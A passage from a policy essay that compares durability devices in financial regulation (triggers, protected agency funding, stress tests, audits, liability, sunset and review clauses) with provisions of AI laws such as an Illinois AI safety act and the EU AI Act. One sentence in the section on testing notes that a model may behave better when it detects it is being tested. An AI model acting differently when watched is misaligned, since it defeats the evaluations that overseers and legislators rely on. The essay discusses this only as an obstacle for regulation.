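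AI laws face the same problem of what to measure. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (the governor signed a later version in July 2026). The total included later fine-tuning, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by splitting the work. But computing power is only an input, and a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model below the limit.

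The Illinois bill therefore also requires the largest developers to define capability thresholds, assess whether their models reach them and apply safeguards. Capability thresholds are closer to what lawmakers care about, but each developer chooses its own. Anthropic's pledge to pause used such thresholds, and the company dropped the pledge as its models approached them.

A capability trigger would work better if it responded to early signs, such as a model completing several steps of a dangerous task, before any model can complete the whole task. The law would also have to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were. An unclear result leaves the model unrestricted if the safeguards apply only after someone proves the danger, but keeps the safeguards in place if they apply until the developer shows that the danger is low.

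### Protected funding and independence

A rule also loses force if politicians underfund the agency that enforces it. The Dodd-Frank Act let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress every year. The bureau could take up to 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. McDonnell considered a separate budget one of the most important parts of an agency's independence. Republicans in Congress vowed to block appointments to the bureau unless Congress reduced that independence, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

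The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding by 7 votes to 2 in May 2024, but the bureau's own leader could still refuse the money and a bare majority in Congress could still cut it. In 2025 the Trump administration's acting director declined to request more money, told staff to stop most work and tried to dismiss most of them, which led to a long legal fight. That July Congress cut the funding cap by almost half, from 12 to 6.5 percent, in a budget law that the Senate passed by 51 votes to 50.

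Independence also does little to curb an agency's own optimism. The Federal Reserve has one of the most secure budgets in government, yet it kept the countercyclical buffer at zero. McDonnell and Dan Schwarcz, another law professor, suggest attaching "regulatory contrarians" to agencies. These are independent offices that challenge an agency's thinking but have little or no power to make rules. McDonnell admits the hard part is getting the agency to listen.

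AI institutes began with much weaker protection than the consumer bureau. The American and British governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 inside existing departments, without a law that fixed their duties or guaranteed their budgets. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials didn't need a vote to change either institute's focus, though the new names don't prove that either has weakened.

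Under the Illinois bill, each large AI developer would pay a share of the cost of administering the act, and the agency could recover a shortfall in later years. A developer couldn't escape the fee by choosing another regulator, as lenders could with the Office of Thrift Supervision, because any company that operates a large model in the state would have to pay. But a few companies would cover the whole cost, so they would have a strong interest in keeping the agency small.

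### Evidence that doesn't depend on disasters

In *Lessons from the Financial 'Accident'*, written for aviation safety specialists, Sparrow (2009) describes a public that blames regulators after a disaster and complains of suffocating rules when it can't remember one. He wants officials to keep people thinking about what could go wrong during quiet periods. They can do this by studying the small events that come before a disaster, including near misses, and by simulating the disaster.

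Stress tests do this for banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan because it doubted the bank's ability to project its losses, even though Citigroup had met the numerical requirements. That gave the public a warning in a profitable year. But officials can soften stress tests without ending them. In 2019 the Fed stopped using doubts like these to reject plans from most banks, and its 2026 changes average the results over two years.

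Tests can also become outdated. In 2001 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote its stress test into a detailed public rule. The regulator never updated the model's estimates, and the test assumed a smaller fall in house prices than the one that occurred. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

Developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities by asking them, for example, to plan a cyberattack under controlled conditions. Legislators can learn more from the results than from another year without a catastrophe. But a developer can weaken such a test by choosing easy tasks, making little effort to draw out a model's full abilities, or keeping an old test after the danger has changed. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem with no close equivalent in a bank's balance sheet.

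An outside auditor can check whether a developer did the testing it promised. From January 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require such audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the act's safety framework rules and to assess its internal controls. Under the bill, neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

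These conditions help, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the rating agencies. The audit also mostly measures compliance with a framework the developer wrote, so a company that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

The developer can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the public and the state will see only the redacted version. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives officials an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. A bipartisan federal draft would instead have the government license and oversee the auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

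Company audits have lasted fairly well in finance. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made auditors check companies' internal controls. Romano, a Yale law professor who thinks the requirement was a costly mistake, complains in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. The audits may have lasted partly because accounting firms earned fees from them and so had a reason to defend them. AI auditors could come to have the same reason to defend their audits, whether or not the audits make anyone safer.

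### Liability and insurance

Liability gives private parties a reason to care about safety after officials have lost interest. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has to consider that harm in calm years too, and its insurer has a reason to inspect it. A general duty to take reasonable care also covers new products without a new law.

The main limit is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can earn $2 billion by taking a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners can lose only the $50 billion company, so their expected loss is $0.5 billion. On average they gain by taking the risk, for the same reason the owners of an insolvent thrift gained by gambling.

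Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference, but insurance can also weaken in calm years. From 1996 to 2006, the law generally stopped the FDIC from charging premiums to well-capitalized, well-run banks once its fund reached a target, so most banks paid nothing. The fund fell below zero in 2009, and GAO put its balance at minus $7.4 billion at the end of 2010. The FDIC had to raise more from banks just when they were weakest. Private insurers would face similar pressure, because a rival could win customers by charging less after several years without a claim. Insurers of AI companies also have no record of catastrophes to base prices on.

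So far, AI laws make little use of liability. The European Union dropped its proposed liability rules in 2025. The Illinois bill gives people no new right to sue over a violation, though it leaves their existing remedies in place. Only the attorney general can seek the bill's penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

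### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislators can schedule a second look at a rule in two ways. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it. A review clause requires a study but leaves the rule in force regardless of the outcome.

Whether a rule is permanent or expires unless renewed determines whether inaction helps its supporters or its opponents. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 60 percent chance of supporting a rule, and each decides independently. The chance that all three support it is 0.6^3, or 22 percent, so a rule that expires unless all three renew it has a 22 percent chance of surviving. The chance that all three oppose it is 0.4^3, or 6 percent, so a rule that stays unless all three agree to repeal it has a 94 percent chance. Real politicians don't decide independently, which narrows the gap, but a permanent rule can still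 survive with a level of support too low to renew an expiring one.

Romano wants laws passed in a crisis to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. She argues that legislators under pressure have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that were already available and may not fit the problem. Their mistakes then last, because repeal has to get past both chambers and the president. Under her proposal, a panel of independent experts would judge each law by criteria written into it. For the Dodd-Frank Act, these might be whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. If the committees in Congress did not act on the panel's recommendation in time, the recommendation would automatically go to a vote.

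John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, expects the opposite problem. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". He argues that financial firms are usually better organized than investors, but a crisis lets ambitious politicians rally the public for a time. Once the crisis passes, the firms regain control, officials apply the new law half-heartedly, and Congress eventually cuts it back. Coffee (2018) calls this "a death by a thousand cuts" in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*. On this view, an expiry date makes the law easier to weaken, because the firms only have to block its renewal.

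Romano answers that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on the other side, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also argues that Coffee contradicts himself by saying both that industry dominates the agencies after a crisis and that the agencies repair most flaws in the law. If industry does dominate them, she argues, it would find a public vote in Congress harder to control than a quiet change by an agency.

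The two claims are easier to reconcile than she allows. An agency under industry influence may quickly fix the flaws that cost firms money and leave the ones that let firms take too much risk. But her point about publicity is good. Few voters noticed when the Federal Reserve reinterpreted "engaged principally", whereas the repeal of Glass-Steagall took recorded votes.

The evidence on expiry dates is thin. Thirty-five states passed sunset laws for their agencies in the 1970s, and Romano cites research that found the reviews useful on balance, though they ended no major agency and many states tired of the expense. She also points out that Congress created the CFTC with an expiry date in 1974 and has never abolished it. That history also supports Coffee's argument, because the act that freed most derivatives from oversight in 2000 also renewed the CFTC's authorization. The authorization lapsed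 in 2013, but the agency carried on for years with annual funding, so expiry did not force a decision.

The two sides also disagree about where financial laws come from. Romano (2024) reports that crises and legislation go together, and that laws passed in a crisis differ in their effects. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) challenges the emphasis on panic and argues that major laws have a wider range of causes. If so, an expiry date for every major financial law would also apply to some that Congress had considered carefully.

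*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, also by Romano, describes a "one-way regulatory ratchet" toward more rules. In the American cases, statutes fit that description better than agency rules do. Congress took decades to repeal part of Glass-Steagall, but regulators had already weakened it, and they eased capital rules in 2025 and 2026 without a new law. An expiry date would therefore put statutes, which are more durable, at risk and do little to stop regulators from weakening the rules.

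McDonnell proposes a compromise that would keep Romano's expert panel and her criteria but leave the law in force unless Congress changed it. He thinks it "foolhardy" to expect Congress to renew tough rules in a boom. The weakness is that everyone can ignore a study. The Dodd-Frank Act ordered GAO's 2011 review of prompt corrective action, and regulators generally agreed with the review's recommendation to consider more triggers. Prompt corrective action still relied on capital when Silicon Valley Bank failed 12 years later.

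### What should expire in an AI law

Both sides of this debate have a stronger case with AI. A threshold based on computing power may be outdated within a few years, which favours an expiry date. But an expiry date is also riskier, because AI companies are rich, few in number and much better informed than legislators, and the renewal vote could easily fall in a quiet period.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review its lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The law's requirements stay in force even if the Commission is late, so they can't lapse through neglect, but lawmakers can still change them deliberately. Three years before the first full evaluation was due, lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk uses.

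The Illinois bill also requires reviews, and more often. From 2029, a state agency must report every year and recommend any updates to the act. Each large developer must review its own framework annually. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Developers may instead follow federal rules on incident reporting and audits if those rules are at least substantially equivalent. That condition guards against a weak federal substitute, though Congress could still override the state law altogether.

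A law could make the duties to test models, report incidents and allow audits permanent, while the numerical thresholds that decide which models are covered, which become outdated faster, could expire every two or three years. The law would need a fallback in case the regulator missed the deadline, such as extending the duties to any model at least as capable as those already covered. Otherwise a company could escape the duties by delaying the new thresholds. Canada's renewal clause similarly gives banks a reason to want a new law, because their permission to do business expires without one.

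Frequent review does not help if it covers only past problems. Kregel complains that officials usually adapt rules to prevent a repeat of the last crisis. The panel would therefore need recent test results and the power to ask companies for information.

### What the devices can't prevent

| Device | Pressure it resists | Record in finance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Forgetting, lobbying | The 1991 trigger acted late; the US buffer stayed at zero, while Britain's rose and fell | The measure may lag, or officials may keep discretion |
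| Protected funding | Lobbying | The consumer bureau won in court, then lost almost half its cap | A majority can cut it, and a hostile leader can refuse it |
| Stress or capability tests | Forgetting | Found weak planning at Citigroup; missed the danger at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Testers can make them easier or let them go stale |
| Outside audits | Forgetting | Lasted for larger companies after 2002 | The company picks and pays the auditor |
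| Liability and insurance | Forgetting, obsolescence | Most banks paid no premiums in the decade before 2007 | Harm can exceed what the company or insurer can pay |
| Expiry date | Obsolescence | The CFTC's renewal in 2000 came with deregulation | A good rule can lapse through inaction |
| Ordered review | Obsolescence, some forgetting | GAO's advice on triggers changed little | Legislators and regulators can ignore it |

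None of these devices has stopped a determined majority. Congress can rewrite a trigger, cut a protected budget or cancel a review by passing another law. The devices work best when most legislators have no strong view and a small group wants a change that few people will notice.

Making change harder in general would protect existing rules but also block new ones. McDonnell makes this point about court challenges and the other hurdles that American agencies face when they write rules. It matters more for AI than for banking, because most of the stronger AI rules don't exist yet, and the same hurdles would help keep them from passing.

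Entrenchment also weakens democratic control, because it lets current legislators bind later voters who may know more and want something else. Legislators writing AI rules know unusually little about the systems those rules will cover in ten years. A less restrictive approach is to leave the decision to a later majority but require it to consider recent test results, hold a recorded public vote and publish its reason. This approach can't preserve a rule that most voters no longer want.
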